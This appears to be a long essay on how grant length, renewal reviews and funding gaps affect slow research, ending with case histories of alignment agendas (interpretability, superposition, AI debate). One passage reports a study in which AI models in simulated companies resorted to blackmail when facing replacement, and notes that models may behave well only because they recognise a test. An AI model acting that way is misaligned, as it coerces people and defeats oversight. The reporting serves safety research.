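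In another part of the survey, an anonymous donor offered each professor a choice between two grants. The shorter one had a stated value and lasted two to five years. The longer one lasted six to ten years, and the professor had to say what value would make the two grants equally attractive. The donor would pay all the money at the start, but anything left at the end would expire, with no extensions.

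On average, the shorter grant offered $782,000 over 3.5 years, and professors wanted $607,000 to accept one lasting eight years. They would thus give up about $175,000 for 4.5 more years, or $39,000 a year. Myers and Tham then fitted a simple formula to the answers, in which the value of a grant is proportional to

A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount of money, D is the duration, and γ is the weight on money. They estimated γ at 0.77.

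For example, with these weights, the average professor would trade a $500,000 grant lasting 36 months for one of about $458,000 lasting 48 months. The extra 12 months are therefore worth about $42,000, or $3,500 a month. The professor values a one-third increase in duration only as much as about 9% more money.

In their discussion, Myers and Tham say that professors value a 1% increase in a grant's money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in its duration. The weight of 0.77 gives a ratio of about 3.3. Excluding the 5% of respondents who were most willing to give up money raises the ratio to about 4.5.

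The extra year in these figures comes with no extra money. In the example, the professor's budget falls from about $13,900 a month to $9,500. Someone who asks an alignment funder for a two-year grant usually wants the same monthly pay for twice as long, and so twice the money in total. The low value professors place on extra time alone does not show that they would be indifferent to that offer. In the formula, doubling both the money and the duration doubles the grant's value.

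### Who would apply

Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably matters more for who applies than for what recipients do. They reason that the effects on strategy were small, while professors differed quite a lot in how they traded money against time. They divided the sample into fifths using five characteristics that should affect this trade. The fifth with the weakest preference for money would give up about $71,000 for an extra year on an average grant, compared with $44,000 for the fifth with the strongest preference.

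A funder could use such differences to sort applicants. Suppose it offers a choice between $500,000 over three years and $400,000 over six. By the formula, professors in the first group would choose the six-year grant, because they would take it for anything above about $384,000. Those in the other group would choose the three-year grant, because they would want at least $427,000 to take the longer one.

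The theorist has some of the traits associated with choosing the longer grant. His work needs little money, and professors with cheaper research were more willing to trade money for time. Among broad fields, professors in the humanities valued an extra year most, at $66,000, and those in the natural sciences least, at $53,000. Scientists were similarly divided over the real NIH programme. Some were glad to accept less money for more stability, while others feared having to lay off staff, which is less of a concern for a theorist who has none.

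But long, small grants also appeal to cautious people. The most risk-averse third of professors would give up $63,000 to make a grant one year longer, compared to $52,000 for the least risk-averse third. A funder hoping for bold new theories of agency could get more applications from theorists but also more from people who mainly want a few years with little pressure, so it would still need reviewers who can tell the two groups apart.

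All of this is inferred from stated preferences, because the survey didn't observe anyone deciding whether to apply. Some of those preferences are also uncertain. In slides from July 2023, Myers and Tham listed less effective fundraisers among those with the strongest preference for money, but their December paper listed more effective fundraisers instead. Even the groups most willing to trade money for time put much more weight on money, so making a grant longer without adding money would probably change the mix of applicants only modestly.

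### From professors to alignment researchers

The professors in the survey earned an average of $157,000 a year, about $25,000 of it from grants. They also had an average of $431,000 in research funding guaranteed over the next five years, though a few very large sums pull that average up. For most of them, the hypothetical grant would add to an existing income.

An independent alignment researcher may have no income besides the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research. The professors' formula implies that about $49,000 spread over two years would be as good as this grant. That is about $2,000 a month instead of $5,000, and few people could live on it. The survey included no grants this short or this small, so there is no data to support using the formula here.

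People who live on their grants should therefore be even less willing than professors to trade money for time. The survey has some evidence for this, since an extra year was worth about $48,000 to the third of professors who drew the largest share of their salary from grants, compared to $63,000 to the third who drew the smallest share. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used other questions from the same survey and found that the median researcher would give up only ten cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. So a professor would probably lose less by giving up grant money than someone with a grant like Shimi's, much of which may well be pay.

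Longer grants could change independent researchers' strategies a lot or very little. A long grant with full pay provides a salary as well as time, so it gives an independent researcher some of the job security that professors get from tenure. If security and grant length each strengthen the other's effect, that researcher might change plans more than any professor in the survey would. But a researcher who must find a new job or funder in two years is in much the same position as an untenured professor, and longer grants did not make untenured professors bolder. Two guaranteed years may be too few to change what someone dares to work on, while four or five could change it a lot. The survey is not enough to resolve this, since its shortest grant was two years and many alignment researchers are choosing projects with only one year of funding.

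No replication of the experiment or later version of the paper has turned up. RePEc's *Kyle Roy Myers*, a page in an index of economics research, lists only the 2023 version. The nearest independent survey is *Most scientists prefer small and mid-sized research grants* (Dimke, Norn and Zinner, 2019), which asked Danish scientists to describe their ideal grant. Most wanted a small or medium one. That doesn't contradict the American result, since a scientist can want a modest grant and still refuse to give up part of it for a later deadline.

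The professors also had nothing at stake when they answered. Ticking "pursue riskier projects" is easy, and it sounds better than admitting that they would use a $1 million grant to do more of the same work. Bertolotti and colleagues checked for one common problem, that some people name high prices for anything hypothetical, and found little sign of it. However, their check covered questions about giving up salary, and it can't show whether a professor would keep to a risky plan once the money arrived.

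Economists' publication records after tenure give a reason for doubt. In *Why do we tenure?*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2016) followed academics who passed through the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Both the number of papers they published and the share that became "home runs", measured by citations, peaked around tenure and then fell for a decade. Risky projects can fail, so a drop in big successes does not prove that these economists avoided risk. But one would not expect that drop if job security reliably led researchers who say they want to take risks to produce bolder work that succeeds.

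## Evidence from medicine and public science on slow projects

Professors in Myers and Tham's survey decided how to spend hypothetical money, whereas drug companies spend real money. In cancer research, an outsider can predict roughly how long a company will have to wait to learn whether a drug works. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found far fewer trials where that wait is long. The drop was steeper for company-funded trials than for government-funded ones.

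### Why slow cancer drugs pay badly

Before selling a new drug in the US, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. For a cancer drug, working usually means helping patients live longer. A trial that compares deaths has to continue until enough patients have died, so it takes longest when patients would live a long time even without the drug.

Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, one took three years and the other took 18. The three-year trial tested a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. Its researchers followed the typical patient for about 13 months and found that the treatment added 3.9 months of life. The 18-year trial tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, and its researchers followed the typical patient for nine years. A biotechnology company paid for the shorter trial, and the National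 Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the longer one.

In Budish and colleagues' model, companies avoid drugs that need long trials because of patents and impatience. A US patent lasts 20 years from the filing date, and companies nearly always file before trials begin, so an 18-year trial leaves only two years of protected sales. Managers may also discount distant profits more heavily than society would.

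Society prefers to have a drug sooner too, so a shortage of slow trials doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. The model therefore compares the firm's gain with society's. Society benefits from the day the drug goes on sale until a better one replaces it, while the firm profits only until the patent expires. Measured in present value, the firm's share of the drug's useful life is

(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − ηδ) × (η^L − η^P·δ^(P−L))

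Here L is the number of years from invention to sale, and P is the length of the patent. δ is the value society places on a year of use if it comes one year later, allowing for the chance that the drug becomes obsolete. η is the firm's extra discount factor, which is 1 if the firm is no more impatient than society and lower if it is more impatient.

The table uses the lengths of the two prostate trials for L, with illustrative values of 0.95 for δ and 0.98 for an impatient firm's η.

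| Source of distortion | Firm's share, 3-year wait | Firm's share, 18-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
| Impatience only | 68% | 50% |
| 20-year patent only | 58% | 10% |
| Both | 48% | 7% |

With these numbers, the patent accounts for most of the slow drug's disadvantage, but the trial data can't show which source matters more in practice. The formula also ignores a US law that restores up to five years of the patent time a drug loses in trials.

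Alignment researchers rarely depend on patents, but a fixed-term grant creates a similar problem because its term begins when the work does. The delayed theory agenda in the waiting-time model uses up two years of its grant before it can have a checkable result. The model's remedy for patents is to start the term when the drug goes on sale. A funder could likewise schedule the renewal review for a fixed time after the earliest date a result could arrive.

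### Fewer trials where patients live longer

Budish and colleagues combined a US registry of cancer patients' survival with a government registry that lists which patients can join each cancer trial. They divided patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread, then counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. The average group had 945 trials.

Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom live another five years. About 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom live that long. Only 523 were prevention trials, which can take the longest.

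Across the 201 groups, each ten-percentage-point rise in the five-year survival rate went with 8.7% fewer trials, or about 11% fewer after adjusting for the number of patients in each group. The drop is similar between stages of the same cancer and remains after excluding cancers that had spread to distant organs, so intense research on dying patients doesn't fully explain it. But counting trials gives an 18-year trial the same weight as a three-year one, so if long trials cost more, the gap in spending is smaller than the gap in trials.

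The registry lists the sponsor for about half of the trials, so companies can be compared with public funders. A ten-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones, which makes the private drop about 1.5 times as large. Budish and colleagues describe it as 35% larger because they divide the difference between the two drops by the private drop. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, which is longer than a patent lasts.

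Most alignment funders outside the AI companies are charities or governments, with no patents to lose and no shareholders, so the public figure is the closer comparison. It suggests that funders without a profit motive still back fewer slow projects. This may be reasonable, since an early answer is worth more than a late one. Public trials also often test new uses for existing drugs, so public funders' choices partly depend on which drugs companies chose to develop. Alternatively, public funders may be deliberately filling gaps that companies leave, and would run even fewer slow trials if companies ran more.

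Budish and colleagues argue that public subsidies for drug development should increase with the length of the trial. A company will accept a very long trial only for an unusually valuable drug, so the slow drugs it narrowly rejects tend to be better than the fast ones. The argument needs some strong assumptions about how many good ideas of each kind exist. If it carries over to grants, and an impatient funder has narrowly rejected both a fast proposal and a slow one, a second funder choosing between them should lean towards the slow one.

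### A faster test for blood cancers

Early-stage cancers might, however, attract fewer trials for reasons unrelated to waiting. Their treatments may be scientifically harder to improve on, or patients may want new drugs less. Leukaemias and lymphomas offer a way to check, because the FDA accepts an early measure for these blood cancers. Blood counts and bone marrow tests show whether a treatment is reducing the cancer long before anyone can compare deaths. In Budish and colleagues' sample of approved drugs, 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared to 53% for other cancers.

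If companies and public funders are deterred by the wait for results, accepting a surrogate endpoint should reduce the shortfall in trials for patients who live longer, whereas it should make no difference if the cause is scientific difficulty or weak demand. A ten-point rise in the survival rate was associated with about 11% more trials for blood cancers, which have an accepted surrogate, but about 11% fewer for other cancers. At any given survival rate, blood cancers had on average about twice as many trials as other cancers.

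Blood cancers had more trials than other cancers only where the surrogate saved time. Among cancers with very poor survival, where trials are short even without a surrogate, the two groups had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials at every survival rate.

This test is clever but imperfect. Surgeons can often remove a small solid tumour but not a leukaemia, so among patients with good prospects, drugs may matter more for those with blood cancers, which would produce some of the same pattern. Still, the history of cancer prevention drugs fits the explanation based on waiting. The FDA had approved six, and every one either relied on a surrogate or came out of publicly funded trials. For example, the makers of cervical cancer vaccines could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the cancer, without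 waiting decades to see whether they prevented the cancer itself.

Budish and colleagues use the comparison with blood cancers to estimate that each year taken off the wait increases research by 7% to 23%. They also estimate that if other cancers had been as quick to test as blood cancers, US patients diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $89 billion, with a margin of error from $7 billion to $172 billion. Patients would gain from faster trials even if every company were perfectly patient, so companies' impatience doesn't explain all of this loss.

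### When the early measure is wrong

A surrogate helps patients only if improving it also improves the outcome they care about. Doctors can measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood whose level rises with the extent of prostate cancer. But PSA doesn't cause the cancer's harm, so a drug could lower PSA without helping anyone live longer. Budish and colleagues point out that an invalid surrogate could increase research spending without improving survival.

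The additional trials that used blood counts as a surrogate for survival seem to have led to better treatment as well as more approvals. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers. The difference was largest among cancers where patients already lived fairly long, which is where the surrogate saved the most time.

The FDA can approve a drug based on a promising but unproven surrogate, on the condition that the company keeps studying the drug. If the later study finds no benefit, or the company never does the study, the FDA can take the drug off the market. A grantmaker could similarly treat a promising early sign as enough for another year or two of funding, but not as proof that the agenda is sound.

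Finding a good surrogate can be slow research. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. After further trials confirmed the link, companies could test heart drugs by measuring blood pressure or cholesterol, and nearly all of the drugs that now prevent heart attacks reached the market this way. No single company had much reason to pay for the Framingham study, because its competitors would have benefited just as much.

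### Risky grants and renewal

Medical research also provides the best data on renewal reviews. The R01, the main grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), usually runs for four or five years, after which the researcher competes for another term. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines about 103,000 R01 terms between 1980 and 2015, of which the NIH renewed 45%.

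Risk is hard to measure, so Azoulay and Greenblatt used four signs of it in the papers from each grant. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants on each measure with the safest tenth.

| Type of risk | Sign of it in the grant's papers | Drop in renewal rate | Drop as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Large gap in citations between the best and worst paper | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
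| Disruption | Later work cites a paper but ignores the sources it built on | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that are new to the researcher | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that comparable grantees did not propose | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

The comparison controls for the researcher's age, degree, gender, citations and past funding, the institution's funding, the year, the length of the grant, and the committee that reviewed it. Also controlling for the number and quality of papers from the grant shrinks some of the gaps but doesn't remove them.

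These controls can't account for things reviewers notice that aren't recorded in the database. For example, a researcher who moves into an unfamiliar field may write a weaker renewal application, which reviewers would be right to mark down. A statistical check suggests that hidden factors would have to matter more than all the measured ones to explain the results away, but Azoulay and Greenblatt still describe their findings as associations, not causal effects. They also can't tell whether a researcher's application was rejected or never sent. They had to leave out grants that produced no papers, which probably include some of the riskiest.

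Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty for risk is too large, although some penalty could be sensible because many risky projects are bad. First, on most measures, the penalty is larger for new investigators, about whom reviewers know least and have most to learn. Second, among grants that the NIH renewed, the riskier ones generally led to papers that patents cited more often, as expected if reviewers held risky work to a higher standard. This second result is weaker than the renewal gaps because it reverses for one of the four measures after adjusting for earlier productivity.

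None of the four measures records how long a project takes to produce results, so this is only indirect evidence about slow work. It does show that a four- or five-year grant isn't enough to make reviewers tolerant. The theorist could get a grant that long and still face a committee that prefers a steady series of modest papers. The same data show that the NIH renewed grants on novel topics more often, so the newness of his definition of agency might help him.

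Some evidence also suggests that researchers change their plans after a rejection. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe a study of early-career applicants to the European Research Council, a large public funder. Rejected applicants later did less highly novel work than funded ones, apparently to make their next application safer. People worry about a similar shift away from slow projects in alignment research, though novel work is not necessarily slow.

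The same review traces one funder's caution to its panel meetings. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were up to two percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores, when the average success rate was 21%. Some funders now let each panel member approve one proposal that the others dislike. An alignment funder could try this with theory proposals at almost no cost.

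### What a gap between grants costs

Even researchers who win renewal may have to wait for the money. Between 2005 and 2018, more than a fifth of successful renewals of the NIH's R01 grants arrived over 30 days after the old grant ended. Committees can be late, and when Congress is slow to pass a budget, the NIH may delay grants because it doesn't know how much it can spend.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university payrolls to US tax and earnings records to compare staff at labs that had a funding gap with staff at similar labs that did not. In labs that depended on a single R01, a gap raised by three percentage points, or about 40%, the chance that a staff member would no longer be working anywhere in the US. About half of those losses look permanent. All of these labs eventually won their renewals, so people left projects that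 reviewers had decided to continue.

Graduate students and postdocs fared worse, with their chance of leaving US employment rising by about six percentage points, according to Good Science Project's summary of the study, *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* (2024). The relative earnings of staff in the interrupted labs also fell by 20%, so they weren't simply moving to better-paid jobs in industry. In labs with more than one R01, a funding gap had no effect on employment.

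In *Science, Interrupted*, an earlier paper on the same kind of funding gap, Tham (2020) found that labs with a single grant started cutting their spending before the money ran out. At the lowest point they spent 94% less than labs without a gap, and they caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. Labs with several grants moved money around and kept their spending steady. The estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether research output fell. The gaps also weren't random, and the NIH may have renewed its favourite projects first, though this is less of a problem for the spending results.

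This evidence applies to alignment more easily than the cancer data does, because researchers in any field need a steady income. An independent researcher with one grant is like a single-grant lab whose only employee is its head. Short grants also create more opportunities for a funding gap. Over five years, someone on a five-year grant faces one renewal, while someone on one-year grants faces five. If each renewal carried a one-in-five risk of a gap, as at the NIH, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one gap would be 20% on the long grant and 67% on the short ones. Alignment funders may be more or less punctual than the NIH.

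The NIH has probably become a less dependable source of funding since these studies. It awarded 24% fewer R01s in 2025 than expected, according to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a report from ITIF, a Washington policy institute.

A funder can reduce the damage without offering longer grants. The Good Science Project suggests that the NIH extend expiring single grants by up to six months while a decision is pending, and subtract the money from the renewal if the grant is renewed. A funder that did this for a one-person alignment grant of $60,000 a year would risk at most $30,000.

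### The case against longer grants

José Luis Ricón is more sceptical of longer grants, which the evidence above seems to favour. In *Fund People, not Projects V*, a 2021 essay on his blog Nintil, he argues that a series of shorter grants with milestones can support long projects just as well, and lets the funder move money when a project goes badly.

Ricón starts with the physicist Max Planck, whom advocates of patient funding often cite. Planck finished his doctorate around 1879 and published his theory that energy comes in discrete amounts in 1900. Donald Braben, who ran a funding scheme for unconventional research, describes this as a 20-year search that no modern grant system would have supported. Ricón replies that Planck spent those years on a series of smaller projects that he could have explained to a committee, rather than on one problem, and eventually came across a problem that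 turned out to be enormously important.

Ricón's reading seems fairer to the history, but it doesn't show that short grants would have worked. As the essay mentions, Planck became a professor in Berlin at 30, with strong backing from the leading physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, and kept the job until he retired. He made his discovery about 12 years into that job. His career is better evidence for the value of job security than for any particular grant length.

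Nintil also says more broadly that no example comes to mind of a long project that nobody could assess along the way. The Human Genome Project took over a decade and produced useful results throughout, and the Apollo programme was testing rockets within two years. Even a mathematician who hasn't solved a problem after a year can show colleagues the failed attempts, and they can judge whether those attempts were sensible.

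Those examples are mostly engineering, where a working prototype is good evidence that the final product will work. In the 18-year prostate trial, by contrast, a funder could check every year that the doctors were recruiting patients and keeping proper records, but those checks wouldn't show whether the treatment extended lives. Similarly, other mathematicians might be able to tell that the theorist works hard and chooses reasonable problems, but not whether his definition of agency will ever be useful. Ricón has a good answer to the fear that slow researchers will waste the money, but less to offer a funder who wants to know whether the approach is sound.

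Franzoni and Veugelers are also doubtful about milestones. They say that paying in stages suits projects that can start small, run quick tests or meet clear interim goals, and that such projects are the exception in the natural sciences, where equipment is often expensive. A theorist doesn't need expensive equipment and can start small, but will find it harder to set a clear interim goal.

Some of Ricón's claims about earlier research are better supported than others. He is right that the success of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute can't be credited to its long grants, because the institute also chooses exceptional people and gives them more money. Franzoni and Veugelers make much the same point. The study he has in mind found that these scientists produced more hits and more flops than NIH grantees, but it could not separate the effect of grant length from the effects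 of how the institute selects and reviews people.

He is less fair to Manso's theory of rewarding early failure. He criticises it for judging researchers only on their final output and leaving no room for interim reports, but his own summary of the theory includes Manso's view that timely feedback is essential. A funder also can't tolerate an early failure without seeing it.

Ricón also cites a survey by the US National Science Foundation in which 96% of grantees thought that longer grants would help them pursue riskier ideas. He said this would be interesting to test. Myers and Tham later came close to testing it and found no clear effect on risk-taking. In the National Science Foundation survey, 40% of grantees preferred more money and 24% preferred longer grants, which matches Myers and Tham's results.

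The newer studies raise more doubts about Ricón's own proposal, a series of short grants. As he notes, it works only if researchers trust reviewers to treat unfinished work fairly, and the NIH data give people with risky projects some reason for doubt. More renewals also mean more chances of a gap in funding. Ricón acknowledged in his essay that he had little evidence on either problem.

Nintil's most useful suggestion, which deals with part of the difficulty, is a grant for a whole research programme. Suppose a biologist needs five years to develop a cheaper laboratory test and another five to make an important discovery with it. A committee that sees only the cheaper test will be unimpressed, so the biologist may choose a lesser project that looks finished after five years. Under Nintil's proposal, the funder approves the ten-year plan at the start and guarantees the second half if the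 test works. This improves on an ordinary staged grant because the people who judge the milestone already know what it is for. The same arrangement could help the theorist, since a list of definitions looks much better to someone who has agreed that the definitions have to come first.

### What alignment lacks

Everyone involved in a cancer trial agrees on what would count as success, even if the result takes 18 years. Alignment theory mostly has no agreed measure of success, so waiting longer won't necessarily settle whether a theorist's definition is useful.

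Evaluations are in a better position because their scores are a surrogate that people can compare with the real outcome, at least for systems already in use. If a test predicts that an AI agent will hide its mistakes, people can use the agent for a few months and count how often it does. Nobody can yet make that comparison for systems much more capable than today's.

An early measure of progress that funders accept will probably attract researchers to slow alignment agendas, as blood counts attracted trials to slow-progressing blood cancers. But blood counts were useful because doctors had survival records to compare them with, and could have stopped relying on the counts if they no longer predicted survival. If a funder rewarded theorists for an early sign of progress that turned out to be as misleading as PSA might be, the number of theorists would rise just the same, and it might take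 years for anyone to notice the problem. The field's closest equivalent to survival records is the history of its older agendas, a few of which have run long enough to compare what looked promising early on with what happened later.

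## How long alignment agendas have taken to produce checkable results

In the waiting-time model, a sound theory agenda takes four years on average to produce its first checkable result. Most real agendas have been quicker. Even the slow ones usually had a theorem or a small experiment within about a year, but that first result was weak evidence about whether the approach was sound. Evidence that seriously changed people's minds often took two to six years, and some agendas still don't have it.

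### Evaluations and four-month projects

People in the Anthropic Fellows Program spend four months on an empirical safety question, with a mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. That share could rise, since the latest fellows may not have had time to write up their results.

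The 65% figure doesn't mean that 65% of alignment ideas work out in four months. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and because the aim is a public output such as a paper, they have good reason to leave out questions that need two years. The figure also includes a paper whether or not its finding turns out to matter.

In one of these projects, fellows put 16 leading AI models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some took harmful actions, including blackmail. The results came out in mid-2025, within about six months of the programme's start, with code that others could rerun. These results would have satisfied a reviewer at the end of a one-year grant. A three-year review would take place in 2028, and its most useful check will be whether models that behaved badly in the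 simulation also behaved badly in real companies. Good scores will be harder to interpret than bad ones, because a model may behave well because it recognises that it is in a test.

### Interpretability and what neurons mean

Interpretability experiments are faster still. *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a guide for newcomers, sorts research skills by how soon a person gets feedback on them: minutes to hours for running and debugging an experiment, weeks for knowing when to change direction, and months for coming up with good research ideas. Yet one idea about neurons, the small units that make up a network, shaped much of the field for more than six years before anyone broadly challenged it.

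In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed in *Zoom In* that neural networks consist of features that people can understand, that these features connect to form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called these three claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

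Olah and colleagues had a checkable result from the start. InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, has neurons that respond to curves, and they offered seven kinds of evidence for this. For example, when they rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started responding. They also set a network's connections by hand, following their own explanation, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

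Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits hard to study, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are 25 possible connections to sort out. Olah and colleagues suspected that neurons become polysemantic because the network spreads each feature over many neurons to fit in more features, which they called superposition.

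A small example shows how superposition could work. Suppose a network has two neurons to represent three features. It can assign the features three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a later layer that measures along the three directions gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero gives the right answer. But if the first two features are both active at strength 1, they interfere, and the layer gets only 0.5 for each. The network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons if those features are rarely active at the same time. A single neuron will then respond to unrelated things.

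If this is how real networks work, researchers have to untangle them before studying them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed the effect in tiny networks, some of which developed polysemantic neurons like those in real ones. A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to do the untangling. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few items from a long list:

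activity ≈ constant + Σ (strength of feature i × direction of feature i)

They applied it to a small language model with 512 neurons, using lists of up to 131,072 features, and argued that the typical feature made sense to people. But they wrote that they had not found a satisfactory simple measure of whether the method was working.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team whose negative results appear in Arb Research's review, tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks the detector had never seen. They reasoned that if the method would eventually help with ambitious goals, it should already make something new possible. A simple classifier using all of the model's internal activity at one point was nearly perfect. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples,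 and one using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. The team suggested that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

Sparse autoencoders have also performed poorly in tests where researchers know the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data built from known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

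### The 2026 challenge

These results counted against one way of untangling networks. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most networks didn't need untangling. Cammarata had worked on *Zoom In* and, with Olah, had found its main example of superposition, a circuit that seemed to hide a car feature among several dog neurons. If it did, later neurons should recover the car from that combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that none of them do, and knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

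The essay also offers a simpler explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons: its design made the later layers learn badly. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole, so a neuron may have two jobs, one at each pole. Cammarata counts another 7% or so of poles as having two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% as not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how strong a response has to be before it counts,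 and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", and it is partly a matter of taste whether it has one job or three.

Other evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons were enough to explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features, partly because they measured the layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

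In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the specialised parts of another model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish text that makes a neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy.

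In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Shone did this work as an Anthropic fellow, so a short mentored project helped test the years-old assumption that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

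The dispute isn't over. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reported tests of 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit on added error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each word or piece of a word, and the largest needed about 286,000. People might understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow what they do together. The reply didn't test the 90% estimate, but inneratom-ai plans to do so next.

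Neurons must also pass the practical test that sparse autoencoders failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no extra training, and using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

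A reviewer in March 2021 would have seen strong evidence about curve detectors and could reasonably have renewed the work. A reviewer in March 2023 would have seen a clear theory of superposition and tests on tiny networks, but no proven way to untangle a real network. Either reviewer could have asked for a second example of the car circuit. Asking would have taken very little effort and, if Cammarata is right, would have exposed the problem years earlier.

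### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (May 2018) that two AI systems debate a question in short turns before a human judge. The judge needs to be able to follow the argument, but not to answer the question alone.

Their main theoretical argument is an analogy with computational complexity. A judge who can check only a short proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. One PSPACE problem is working out who wins certain board games. A complete answer covers every possible reply to every move, which is far too much for the judge to read. But each debater can choose the best moves for its own side, so the judge needs to check only a single game.

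The paper also included a small experiment in which two AI debaters chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to the judge, an image classifier that could see only a few of them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Debate therefore started with a theorem and a successful experiment, and it still looked promising a year later. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) then studied a formal model of when honesty wins, and acknowledged that few real problems are two-player games.

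The main setback came in December 2020, when Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had come up in OpenAI's experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many steps, at least one of which is wrong, without knowing which one. If there are 100 steps and one error, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but have only a 1% chance of pointing to the bad step. The judge sees 100 plausible statements and an opponent who can't refute any of them.

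So a reviewer in May 2021 would have found a serious objection with no known solution, and a funder could easily have stopped supporting the work. In late 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* improved the theory by designing debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time, whereas the 2018 analogy assumed ideal debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addressed obfuscated arguments directly, but only for arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to small errors.

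Experiments on debate have given mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debate-style arguments didn't help people answer hard reading questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between AI models raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% on questions about stories the judges couldn't read. That is encouraging, but the correct answers were in the stories. Nobody has shown that debate works when the debaters understand a subject far better than any person does.

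Theorems about debate also don't guarantee that training will produce honest play. Resolution, which Irving helped found in 2026, says in its founding post that debate is useless if honest play is the best strategy in theory but practical training can't reach it.

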